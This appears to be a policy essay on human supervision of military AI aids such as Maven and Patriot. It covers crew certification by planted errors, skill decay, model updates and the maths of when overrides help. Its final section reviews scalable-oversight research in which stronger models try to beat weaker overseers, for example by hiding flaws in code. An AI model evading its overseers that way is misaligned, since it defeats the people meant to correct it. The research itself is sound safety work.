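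The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the 2023 directive and required annual reviews after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline, so parts of the 2023 text may be out of date. The memorandum also calls for expanded training, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026).

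NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, describes an unpublished April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine. The revision says that people currently initiate actions, and foresees systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring." The difference between these two arrangements is close to that between Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes. The revision also tells the military to avoid over-reliance on AI without human oversight. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

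The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed more specific rules in its draft defence bill that June. Systems would have to let people supervise and stop them, give controllers enough data to monitor them, and record how they selected targets. The bill would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which would be a good source of test cases. DOT&E, the office that kept finding Patriot training inadequate, would check that systems work in realistic conditions, though the Pentagon had asked to cut the office's budget by two-thirds.

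The new Autonomous Warfare Command might eventually set common training standards. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the command, to be led by a four-star officer, on 30 September 2026 (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in October that each service will set up its own part of it (*Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). In December Vincent (2026) reported on guidance meant to speed up the work (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Senate committee had suggested a similar command responsible for joint training and doctrine. If Hegseth's command takes on that role, it would be an obvious place to decide what a certificate should mean.

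### What a certificate could show

A useful certificate would state something checkable about a crew, for example that it catches at least 90% of the aid's errors. An evaluator can test this by planting errors and counting how many the crew catches, but a mediocre crew can pass a short test by luck.

If a crew catches all 29 planted errors in a test, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its true catch rate is at least 90%. A crew that catches exactly 90% of errors has a 0.9ⁿ chance of catching *n* in a row, which first drops below 5% at 29 errors (4.7%). Showing a higher catch rate takes a much longer test.

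| Claim about the crew | Planted errors needed, with none missed |
|---|---|
| Catches at least 80% | 14 |
| Catches at least 90% | 29 |
| Catches at least 95% | 59 |
| Catches at least 99% | 299 |

Good crews will often fail this test. A crew that catches 95% of errors on average, above the 90% standard, would catch all 29 only 23% of the time. The evaluator could instead use 61 errors and allow up to two misses, which gives the same confidence and lets the 95% crew pass about 41% of the time. Letting crews retake the 29-error test until they pass would be a mistake, because a crew at exactly 90% would have a 13% chance of passing within three attempts, compared with 5% in one.

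Evaluating a crew on ordinary work, without planted errors, would take many cases. If the aid is wrong in 3% of cases, the crew would have to work through about 970 to encounter 29 errors. Somebody would also have to check whether the aid was right in all 970. Otherwise the count would leave out the errors the crew failed to catch.

The 29 planted errors also have to resemble the errors the aid makes in use. If they are all blatant, such as a tank in the middle of a lake, passing the test shows only that the crew catches blatant errors. People who learn to suspect one function of a machine often go on trusting another, so a crew probably needs a separate result for each important kind of error. With three kinds, such as a misidentified vehicle, a wrong location and an old report that looks current, the test needs 87 planted errors.

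The test also has to include correct recommendations, and count how many of them the crew throws away.

It may not be obvious whom to certify in a command post. Dozens of people worked in the operations centre in Morocco, and in a group like that anyone, including the officer who approves a target, may assume that someone else has checked it. People looking at the same Maven screen also won't be independent, so three people who each catch 54% of errors can't be assumed to catch about 90% between them, as they would if they were independent. It would be safer to test the whole group by introducing an error at the beginning and seeing whether anyone stops it before the order to fire.

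### Planting errors without teaching suspicion

The evaluator still has to decide how common the errors should be. The table shows how long a test with 29 errors would take if each case took three minutes, as the decision in Morocco did.

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Cases | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 967 | 48 hours |
| 10% | 290 | 14.5 hours |
| 25% | 116 | 5.8 hours |
| 50% | 58 | 2.9 hours |

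Testers would prefer the last row, but experiments on visual search have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. This is a serious problem in jobs such as X-ray screening. A crew that catches nine errors in ten when half the recommendations are wrong will probably catch a smaller share when only 3% are wrong.

Crews miss more wrong recommendations when errors are rare, and not only because of laziness. Suppose a crew rejects 90% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. In a test where half of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, it rejects 450 wrong ones and 50 right ones, so nine in ten of its rejections are correct. In normal use, with 30 wrong recommendations in 1,000, it rejects 27 wrong ones and 97 right ones, so nearly four in five of its rejections are false alarms. Any crew that gets feedback will start to reject fewer recommendations and so miss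 more errors. If a missed error could kill civilians, the crew may have to accept many false alarms, and it helps if commanders tell the crew this in advance.

Airports have a partial solution called threat image projection. While a screener examines real luggage, the software occasionally adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a bag, then displays a message saying it was a test. Screeners see threats a little more often and get feedback, and supervisors collect results over months rather than in one sitting.

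A command staff could do something similar in exercises. If the staff handled 100 recommendations a week in training and the software altered two of them, they would encounter 29 planted errors in about 15 weeks, at close to the real error rate. The results would probably predict everyday performance far better than those from an afternoon in which every second recommendation was wrong.

Planting errors in live operations would be much more dangerous than projecting fake guns at an airport. A missed projection puts no real gun on the aircraft, but if a staff misses a planted target, somebody might fire at whatever is really there. Planted errors therefore belong in training, or on recorded cases that can't lead to an order. With the airport method, as with scripted Patriot scenarios, people may also learn to recognise the fakes. An altered recommendation could differ from a real error in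 some small way, such as a missing timestamp, and the crew would learn to spot that difference instead of the error.

### When a model update voids the certificate

A certificate covers a crew's use of a particular version of an aid. If the developer replaces the model, the aid may make different errors, and the crew's record with the old version may no longer be good evidence of how well they will handle the new one.

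This can happen even when the update is a clear improvement. In an invented example, the old model is wrong in 30 cases out of 1,000 and the crew catches 90% of those errors, leaving three. The new model is wrong in only 15 cases, but most of the errors it no longer makes were easy to catch. If the crew catches 40% of the remaining 15, nine get through, three times as many as before. An update could just as well make errors easier to catch, so the developer's accuracy figure alone can't show whether more or fewer errors will get past the crew.

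Crews may also lose familiarity that took time to build when a software release changes how an AI aid behaves. RAND's *One Team, One Fight* (2025), a study of the difficulties the Army may meet when it pairs soldiers with AI, gives two examples of such familiarity in human teams. In the best small units, a soldier can recognise another's silhouette and gait in the dark, and the best staffs come to know their commander's style over time. RAND expects the Army to learn from civilian experience with AI but to need a good deal of adaptation. The Army would have to adapt, for example, to AI teammates whose behaviour can change overnight.

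Maven's language model could change for reasons unrelated to targeting. CBS News reported that in May Maven's interface relied on Anthropic's Claude, even though Hegseth had called the company a supply-chain risk. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the June memorandum directs agencies to adopt advanced models quickly from several vendors. Units can also change the aid themselves, since the builder course teaches soldiers to make applications and AI agents for their own commanders. Two battalions that both use Maven might therefore face quite different mistakes.

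Aviation has dealt with a similar problem for decades. An airline pilot needs a type rating, which is a qualification for one type of aircraft. When a manufacturer brings out a new variant of that type, pilots usually take difference training, which covers only what has changed. This training ranges from reading a document to practising in a full simulator, depending on how big the changes are. The Army's drone course is a rough equivalent, with a general qualification first and then certification on a unit's own equipment.

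The system depends on someone correctly judging how much a new version differs from the old one. Pilots of the older Boeing 737 qualified on the 737 MAX with a short computer course that didn't tell them about a new automatic flight-control function. That function contributed to two crashes, which killed 346 people. Boeing had a commercial interest in keeping the training short, and a developer that wants its new model in use quickly would have a similar interest.

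For an AI aid, it is even harder to judge the difference by looking at the design, because a small change in training can alter behaviour in ways nobody intended. But testers can measure it. They could run the old and new versions on the same few thousand recorded cases and compare the errors, without needing a crew at all. The results could then decide what the crew has to do:

- If only the screen has changed, a short briefing and some practice should be enough.
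- If the new version makes the same kinds of errors in new places, the crew needs to see examples and take a short test on them.
- If it makes new kinds of errors, the old certificate should lapse until the crew has passed a full test.

Directive 3000.09 already has a comparable rule for weapons. An autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms change so much that the original approval no longer covers it, and the services must watch for changes that call for more testing. Supervised systems that defend a base against sudden or mass attack, probably including Patriot, are exempt from the senior review. Although the rule concerns approval of the weapon, a commander could also use the same comparison of versions to judge whether the crew's certificate still applies.

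### Cost and tempo

The obvious objection to such testing is the time and work it takes. Someone has to write dozens of convincing errors, establish the right answer for each and replace them when crews start to recognise them. A test in which a quarter of the recommendations are wrong would take about as long as the whole operator course. If the model changed every three months and each change required a full test, every crew would spend about 23 hours a year on tests, not counting training.

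Much of that work can be shared, though. The whole Army could use one bank of several hundred errors, with each crew getting a random selection. A repository like the one in the Senate bill would keep adding real errors to the bank. Most updates would need only a briefing or a short test. Most Maven users don't need the certificate, because someone who uses Maven to track spare parts can do much less harm than someone who uses it to approve targets. Twenty-three hours a year doesn't seem excessive for people who approve targets.

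The objection about speed is harder to answer. Commanders want Maven because it is fast, and a staff trained to check everything may lose that advantage. General Dagvin Anderson, who leads US Africa Command, told CBS News that the United States would be at a disadvantage if it didn't adopt the technology, because its adversaries would.

Checking a single target takes little time. If the staff in Morocco had spent five more minutes on its decision, the decision would have taken eight minutes, which is still 15 times faster than two hours. But five minutes on each of 100 targets adds up to more than eight hours of work, and the staff may be much smaller than before because Maven reduced the number of people needed. A smaller staff would have to save its checks for cases where tests have shown the aid to be weak. Software might also do some of the checking. Targeting experts told Bloomberg that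 an automatic comparison with public sources such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to review.

When a staff has less than five minutes to engage a target, it has to do its checking beforehand, much as a Patriot crew does. Its certification test should run at the same speed. If a staff catches 29 out of 29 errors with ten minutes for each, that shows very little about how it would do with one minute for each.

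A unit may also have to deploy before it can finish its tests. The commander in Puerto Rico said accelerated training was essential because her unit hadn't had immediate access to Maven. The commander of such a unit could let uncertified staff use Maven for maps and supplies, and have a certified staff elsewhere approve the unit's targets until its own people had passed. Barring the unit from using the software would be unrealistic and could leave it worse informed.

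## How supervisors lose skill when a machine does the work

A certificate shows what a crew could do on the day of the test. After that the machine does most of the work, so the crew gets little practice at a task it may suddenly have to take over. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits.

### The ironies of automation

Designers often leave operators the task of taking over when something goes wrong. But because the machine handles the easy cases, operators lose the practice that would help them with the hard ones.

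When experienced operators change a plant's output by hand, they make few adjustments and the output moves smoothly to its new level. Novices overcorrect, so the output swings above and below the target. Bainbridge argued that experienced operators who have spent a long time watching the machine may have become novices again. If they take over and see a strange reading, they may not know whether the plant is faulty or they misjudged a correction. They also need more skill than in normal operation, because something has usually gone wrong by the time they take over.

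Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. An operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, whereas the Patriot crew in the Tornado case had about a minute.

Operators learn from ordinary work in a plant with frequent alarms, but they learn very little in one that almost never needs them. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on training.

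Bainbridge also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would lack that experience. Patriot may have gone through a similar change. Hawley had served with its less automated predecessors, Nike Hercules and Hawk. Soldiers who moved from those systems to Patriot would have brought skills that someone who started on Patriot never had. Hawley says the Army reduced the experience and training of Patriot crews after the 1991 Gulf War.

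### Forgetting, never learning and no longer looking

Skill decay is the loss of an ability through lack of practice. It is easily confused with two other problems that Gary Klein attributed to "smart" technology, in an account that Hawley and colleagues used in 2006. Novices may never acquire the skill, because the machine does the work they would have learned from. Users may also get used to waiting for the machine's answer and stop looking for information themselves. Klein thought this passivity made new users reluctant to work around problems on their own.

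An instructor could find out whether a crew has lost a skill, never learned it, or has it but doesn't use it by hiding the computer's labels and asking the crew to explain a doubtful track. A crew that passed this test a year ago and now fails has probably lost the skill, while one that has never passed probably never learned it. A crew that explains the track well when asked, but never looks at the evidence during a normal shift, needs to get into the habit of checking it more than it needs another course.

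### Skills that fade fastest

A 1998 meta-analysis by Winfred Arthur and colleagues, *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined 53 studies of people who had stopped using a skill. After more than a year without practice, performance had fallen by about 1.4 standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed, the average person then performed worse than about 92% of people fresh from training. Performance fell more on mental tasks than on physical ones.

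Those people had stopped doing the task altogether, whereas a supervisor still watches it every day. Airline pilots are a closer comparison. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots flew with the automation on, by hand, and by hand with only basic instrument readings. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the researchers counted the tasks in which a pilot made at least one significant error in speed, altitude or course.

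The pilots' hand-flying held up fairly well, but some of their mental skills did not. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) gives the example of keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Research from the 1970s had similarly found that after breaks from flying, pilots kept well-learned physical skills but within a few months got worse at recalling procedures, making calculations and keeping track of where they were.

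The simulator study can't show how fast the pilots' skills declined, because it tested only 16 pilots and had no record of how well each had flown years earlier. Its pattern is still worrying for Patriot, because an officer's job is almost entirely mental. A crew that can still work the switches quickly may have lost the ability to judge whether a track fits its label.

### Doctors who used AI to find growths

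During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. An AI system can mark suspected growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who regularly used such a system performed without it.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that nineteen experienced doctors at four Polish centres found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 unassisted examinations in the three months before the centres introduced AI. In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 22.4% of 648 unassisted examinations, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

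Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* reports that once the centres had AI, they chose at random which examinations would use it. That should have stopped doctors from choosing which patients to examine without it. But the earlier patients weren't part of the random assignment, and there was no group of doctors who never got AI. The season, the mix of patients or the doctors' workload might also have changed. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result had surprised him and that over-reliance on AI might be part of the cause. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that other factors might have influenced the result.

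A Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) studied 13 doctors over 5,013 examinations. They compared how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
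|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first period and the last, though the trial could have missed a real decline. For the experienced doctors, the results are consistent with a fall from 28% to roughly 23%, almost as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors' last period came about 17 months after their first, so ordinary learning may have hidden some loss of skill. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations without AI in that last period.

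Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The Polish effect might therefore disappear once doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish doctors had probably stopped searching as carefully rather than lost the ability. Pedersen and colleagues cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues that fits this explanation, in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when AI was on. The Polish doctors presumably knew when AI was off, so knowing that may not be enough to make someone search properly again.

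Japanese researchers led by Okumura found no decline in doctors' unassisted detection over three years, which an editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called a "reassuring signal." But the doctors may also have improved with experience over that time. The evidence that using AI makes experienced doctors worse when they work without it is suggestive but far from settled.

### Programmers who learned with an AI assistant

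The evidence on learning comes from a better-designed study. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn a Python library with or without an AI assistant. More than half had coded for at least seven years, but none had used the library. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a quiz without AI.

Participants who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. Shen and Tamkin call this 17%, though 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. The AI users also weren't significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

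The gap was largest on debugging, or finding out why code fails, which is also the part of the quiz closest to a supervisor's job. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how those programmers learned. The argument for error management training is the same.

Scores seemed to depend a lot on how people used the assistant. Four programmers who had it write all the code finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Seven who asked it only about concepts and fixed their own errors took 22 minutes and scored 65%. The groups were tiny, and because the programmers chose their own approach, the better learners may have been the ones who preferred to ask about concepts.

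Participants took the quiz straight after the tasks, so the experiment can't show whether the gap would last. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, now an old model. Shen and Tamkin expect tools that do more of the work unprompted to harm learning more, because people won't have to think about what to ask.

Beginners may instead gain skill by training with AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six doctors who had trained with or without AI, and those who had trained with it later performed better. Six doctors are too few to settle much, but the result is plausible. An aid that points at a growth while the trainee is looking at it teaches the trainee what growths look like, whereas one that writes a whole program for someone may teach them very little.

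### No measurements from weapon crews

No one seems to have published a measurement of how much skill Patriot crews, or the supervisors of any other automated weapon, lose because the machine does the work. The 5-7 ADA battalion warned that air battle skills fade but gave no rate. The Pentagon's test office found that crews were inadequately trained, but it didn't follow the same crews over time, so its results can't separate skill decay from poor training or turnover. The military has studied how reservists forget their skills, but reservists have been away from the job, while a Patriot crew on alert is at its console.

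The Army could measure skill loss fairly cheaply by testing crews on unfamiliar scenarios when they certify and again after six and twelve months, with the computer's labels hidden in half the scenarios. If some crews practised without labels every month and others didn't, the Army could also learn whether that practice works.

### Ways to keep skills, and what they cost

Trainees could learn to do the task before they get the aid. The programmers' results support this, but learning without the aid takes time. Of the 26 who worked without AI, 4 didn't finish the second task, while everyone with AI did. For Patriot, the Army would need training software that shows the radar data without the computer's labels, because the computer still labels the tracks in semi-automatic mode. Ballistic missiles are too fast for people to engage by hand, so for those, crews could practise little beyond judging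 whether a track is real.

Crews could also work without the aid at set times. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, though she suspected some managers would find the idea laughable. Crews would perform worse in those periods. Judging by their results before and with AI, the inexperienced Norwegian doctors would find polyps in about eight fewer patients per 1,000 examinations if they did 100 of them without AI.

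With a weapon, the equivalent loss could be weaker defence of a city, so crews should practise on recorded tracks while another battery stays on duty. A command post could spend an hour a week picking out targets from raw images and then compare its list with Maven's. It could do this only for a small sample, because if 20 soldiers with Maven really do the work of 2,000, the same 20 could cover about 1% of it by hand.

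Crews can practise rare failures in simulators, and not all simulators have to be expensive. Bainbridge thought a very simple one could teach the basic behaviour of a process, and that only fast, accurate reactions needed a realistic one. Since mental skills seem to fade first, Patriot officers might get much of the practice they need by replaying tracks on a laptop, which would also help with the Army's shortage of training equipment. Practising decisions under time pressure would still require the full cabin and crew.

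Bainbridge wanted simulators to teach general strategies rather than specific responses, whatever the equipment. She found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence.

Another option is to rotate supervisors into posts where people do more of the work themselves. A Patriot officer might spend a few months in an air operations centre identifying aircraft from flight plans, radio calls and several radars. That would exercise the judgement the officer needs when a track's identity is in doubt. But the battery would lose an officer during that time, and Hawley already thought crews left their consoles too soon to become proficient. The skills may not transfer fully, since even air traffic controllers have to train again when they change centres.

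### Skills a supervisor can let go

Keeping every old skill alive would be a waste. Few people still navigate by the stars, and satellite navigation has made most ships safer. It is reasonable to ask why a missile crew should keep practising something the computer does better.

The skill a crew needs depends largely on what happens after an override. If stopping the machine is enough, the crew needs to know when to stop it, but not how to do its job. An airline pilot who switches off the autopilot, however, still has to fly the aircraft. Patriot is in between, because holding fire is easy but leaves the crew exposed if the target really is an incoming missile.

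| Skill | Does a Patriot crew need it to override a wrong label? |
|---|---|
| Calculating where an interceptor will meet its target | No |
| Judging whether a track's speed, height and route fit its label | Yes |
| Finding and using evidence from outside the battery | Yes |
| Knowing the firing mode and the state of the launchers | Yes |
| Fighting a whole air battle without the computer's labels | Only if it must carry on after the computer fails |

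Shen and Tamkin made a similar distinction in their quiz. They tested debugging, reading code and understanding concepts, but left out writing code, partly because they expect the details of syntax to matter less as AI tools spread.

Navigation is a less straightforward example than it looks. The US Naval Academy dropped its full course in celestial navigation in the late 1990s, then brought back short lessons in 2015, partly out of concern about cyberattacks on satellite navigation. But the crew of the Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for a day, needed only to compare the ship's displayed position with another source and take the difference seriously. They failed to do this, though it takes much less skill than navigating by hand with a sextant.

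The harder problem is that people may have to learn a skill even if they can later let it lapse. The programmers who worked without AI got better at debugging because they wrote code and made mistakes, even though the quiz didn't test writing code. Similarly, an officer who will never have to classify the tracks in a raid by hand may still need to classify a few hundred unaided in training to learn what a wrong label looks like.

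## Supervising an aid that outperforms its supervisor

Practising without the aid may keep an officer's skills from fading but won't necessarily make the officer better than the aid. In a US Air Force experiment in September 2025, evaluators rated 97% of the best software's battle plans viable. Military staff typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable. On those figures, a person who corrects the software could easily make its plans worse.

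### The DASH experiments

The experiment was the third Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Six companies and an Air Force team built software that proposes ways to carry out a mission, such as several attack routes for a bomber and the support each would need. American, Canadian and British staff worked on the same kinds of problems, from planning an airstrike to protecting a drifting Navy ship.

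The Air Force judged the plans itself, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* explains that "viable" essentially meant a plan could work with the fuel and forces available. The official account on DVIDS gives no scoring method, number of plans or scores for the other tools, so it is unclear whether the evaluators knew which plans came from software. If they scored only 30 of the best tool's plans and passed 29, its true rate of viable plans could plausibly be as low as 83%.

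The conditions also favoured the software. Staff had one hour for problems outside their normal training, and one junior participant had no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, and the best software retained material that people forgot under pressure. The company behind the 97% result had cleaned the data beforehand. Its software handled one of the 13 steps the Air Force uses to build a plan, and none of the tools was ready for operational use. One officer called some of the software's plans "80% solutions", meaning a good start that still needed work.

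The Air Force has published less about quality in the other rounds.

| Experiment | What the software did | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Suggested which actions to take | Teams decided seven times faster | Errors "on par" with people's |
| DASH 2, 2025 | Matched weapons to targets | Under 10 seconds | Accuracy on par with people's |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Proposed whole courses of action | Under a minute | 97% viable for the best tool, 48% for people |
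| MASH, May 2026 | Combined all three functions | Faster, with analysis continuing | No figures |
| DASH, July 2026 | Recommended actions and courses of action | No figures | No figures |

Staff in the first round worked through a scenario without software and then a similar one with it, according to AFCEA's *Air Force Accelerates Battlefield Decisions With Human-Machine Teaming*. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from practice. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* notes that the Air Force called its results an initial analysis.

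The second round produced far more options than people could check. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. A person reading all of one tool's solutions in that hour would have had about 0.6 seconds for each. In one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%.

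In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude said the errors in that round were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. He concluded that a person would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future. The third round was a weak test of whether developers had fixed that kind of error, because the organisers introduced weather by hand, as airfield closures and delays.

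The May 2026 experiment combined three tools, each from a different developer. One officer said that his team could complete five or six tasks in the time it had needed for one, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* (2026). But errors can accumulate across steps. If a plan required 13 steps, each with an independent 97% chance of being right, and any error spoiled the plan, only 67% of plans would be sound.

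The latest round took place in July 2026, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026). Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* quotes a scientist who says that a well-designed team of people and software can free up operators' attention. None of these accounts reports how often staff rejected bad plans and how often they rejected good ones, the two numbers that would show whether supervision worked.

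### When a supervisor improves on the aid

The importance of those two numbers is easiest to see in a choice between two answers, such as missile or not a missile, where overriding wrong advice always gives the right answer. Let *a* be the share of the aid's advice that is right. The supervisor overrides a share *h* of the wrong advice and a share *f* of the right advice. The team is right when the supervisor accepts right advice or overrides wrong advice:

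Team accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*h*

The aid alone is right in a share *a* of cases. The team does better only if the errors the supervisor corrects, (1 − *a*)*h*, outnumber the right answers the supervisor spoils, *af*. Rearranging gives the condition:

*h*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

| Aid's accuracy | *h*/*f* must exceed | Right advice that a crew catching 60% of errors can override before it does harm |
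|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 15% |
| 90% | 9 | 6.7% |
| 97% | 32 | 1.9% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.6% |

If an aid is 97% accurate, 30 of every 1,000 recommendations are wrong. A crew that catches 60% of these errors corrects 18, but overriding 18 of the 970 correct recommendations would cancel that benefit. More than half of a supervisor's overrides must therefore be right for supervision to improve accuracy. A unit could check this from its records if someone later established the correct answer in each case.

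A supervisor who ignores the aid will outperform it only if they are more accurate than it is. A less accurate supervisor can still improve on the aid's results, but has to choose carefully when to override it. In the convoy experiment by Wright, Chen and colleagues, people who saw the agent's reasons overrode 81% of its wrong suggestions and 9% of its right ones, so they were about nine times as likely to override a wrong suggestion as a right one. The agent was right two times in three, and they greatly improved on its results. At the same ratio, their overrides would make results worse if the aid were more than about 90% accurate.

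Planning can be more forgiving, because staff can reject a plan and ask the software for another. If each new plan had the same independent 97% chance of being viable, staff would improve the result whenever they rejected a larger share of bad plans than of good ones. But a second plan may well repeat the first one's mistake. If staff instead wrote the replacements themselves, and 48% of those were viable, they would have to reject bad plans at more than about 35 times the rate of good ones to improve the result.

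A missile crew can't ask for another answer and wait, so its mistakes have to be weighed by their consequences. For recommendations to fire, let *a* be the share that are right. Overriding a wrong one prevents a false shot, and overriding a right one lets a missile through. The supervisor then reduces the expected harm if:

*h*/*f* > [*a*/(1 − *a*)] × [C(missed missile) / C(false shot)]

| With 97% of recommendations to fire right | *h*/*f* must exceed | Right shots that a crew catching 60% of errors can block |
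|---|---|---|
| A false shot is ten times as bad | 3.2 | 19% |
| The two are equally bad | 32 | 1.9% |
| A missed missile is ten times as bad | 323 | 0.19% |

If the doubtful track might be an airliner, even a fairly error-prone supervisor can therefore be worth having. But at the limit in the first row, the crew would let about 180 missiles through to prevent 18 false shots. A commander might accept that ratio near a civilian air route on a quiet day but reject it during a raid on a city.

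Even when the supervisor does more harm than good, the aid may not be good enough to use alone. The condition compares the team only with the unsupervised aid, but a commander can also decide not to use the aid for that kind of decision.

### People and AI compared with either alone

Experiments suggest that people working with AI often do worse than the better of the two would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations.

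When people were better than the AI, the two together outperformed either alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but adding a person to a better AI lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations. In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision, as a weapon's supervisor is supposed to.

Two tasks from one experiment show the difference. In both, the AI was right 73% of the time.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
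|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In the bird task, people raised accuracy from the AI's 73% to 90%, so they must have corrected at least 63% of its mistakes. In the hotel review task, they introduced more errors than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. This supports training supervisors in the underlying task, though the AI's mistakes on birds may simply have been easier to see.

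The average loss depends on which studies are included. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction when restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023. It also cites a less encouraging experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which teams did no better than the AI alone on cases unlike those the AI had learned from, which is where people most hope a supervisor will help.

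An update by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found a somewhat larger loss with newer systems. It covered 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell 0.35 short of people alone or AI alone, whichever did better. The 0.35 figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage.

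Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as an idea to test in new experiments, because the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also concludes that adding a person to a stronger AI often lowers performance unless someone deliberately designs the collaboration. It bases this on Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis, so it isn't independent confirmation.

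These averages count ordinary mistakes, so a supervisor who slightly lowers accuracy but prevents a rare disaster would look like a failure in most of the experiments. Nobody has run enough trials with military crews to know whether such supervisors exist.

### Weaker judges of stronger systems

AI safety researchers study a similar problem called scalable oversight, which is how to supervise AI systems whose work people can't fully check. In one approach, debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. The theory is that a flaw is easier to spot once an opponent has pointed it out.

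*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested debate between language models, using questions about a story that the judges couldn't read. The debaters could quote from the story, and software confirmed that the quotations were real. Human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate, compared with 60% without help. Much of that gain probably came from the quotations, which gave judges facts they otherwise lacked. Two systems arguing about a Patriot track would have nothing comparable to cite unless one of them had outside evidence.

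In critique, a simpler method, one AI looks for faults in another's work and a person judges the objections. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) found that people working with an AI critic caught about as many bugs in computer code as the critic did alone, and reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. In terms of the override condition, the people kept *h* about the same and lowered *f*. Judging a critic's objections is a more promising job for a supervisor than finding every error unaided.

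Help of this kind may not be enough when the gap in ability is large. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues had weaker AI models oversee stronger ones in four games. When the stronger model was rated 400 points higher on a chess-style scale, the overseer succeeded 52% of the time in debate and 10% when looking for a hidden flaw in code. The overseers were models rather than people, and the stronger models were trying to beat them, whereas a targeting aid's errors are not normally attempts to deceive its crew. An enemy who feeds the aid false data would make the situation more like those games.

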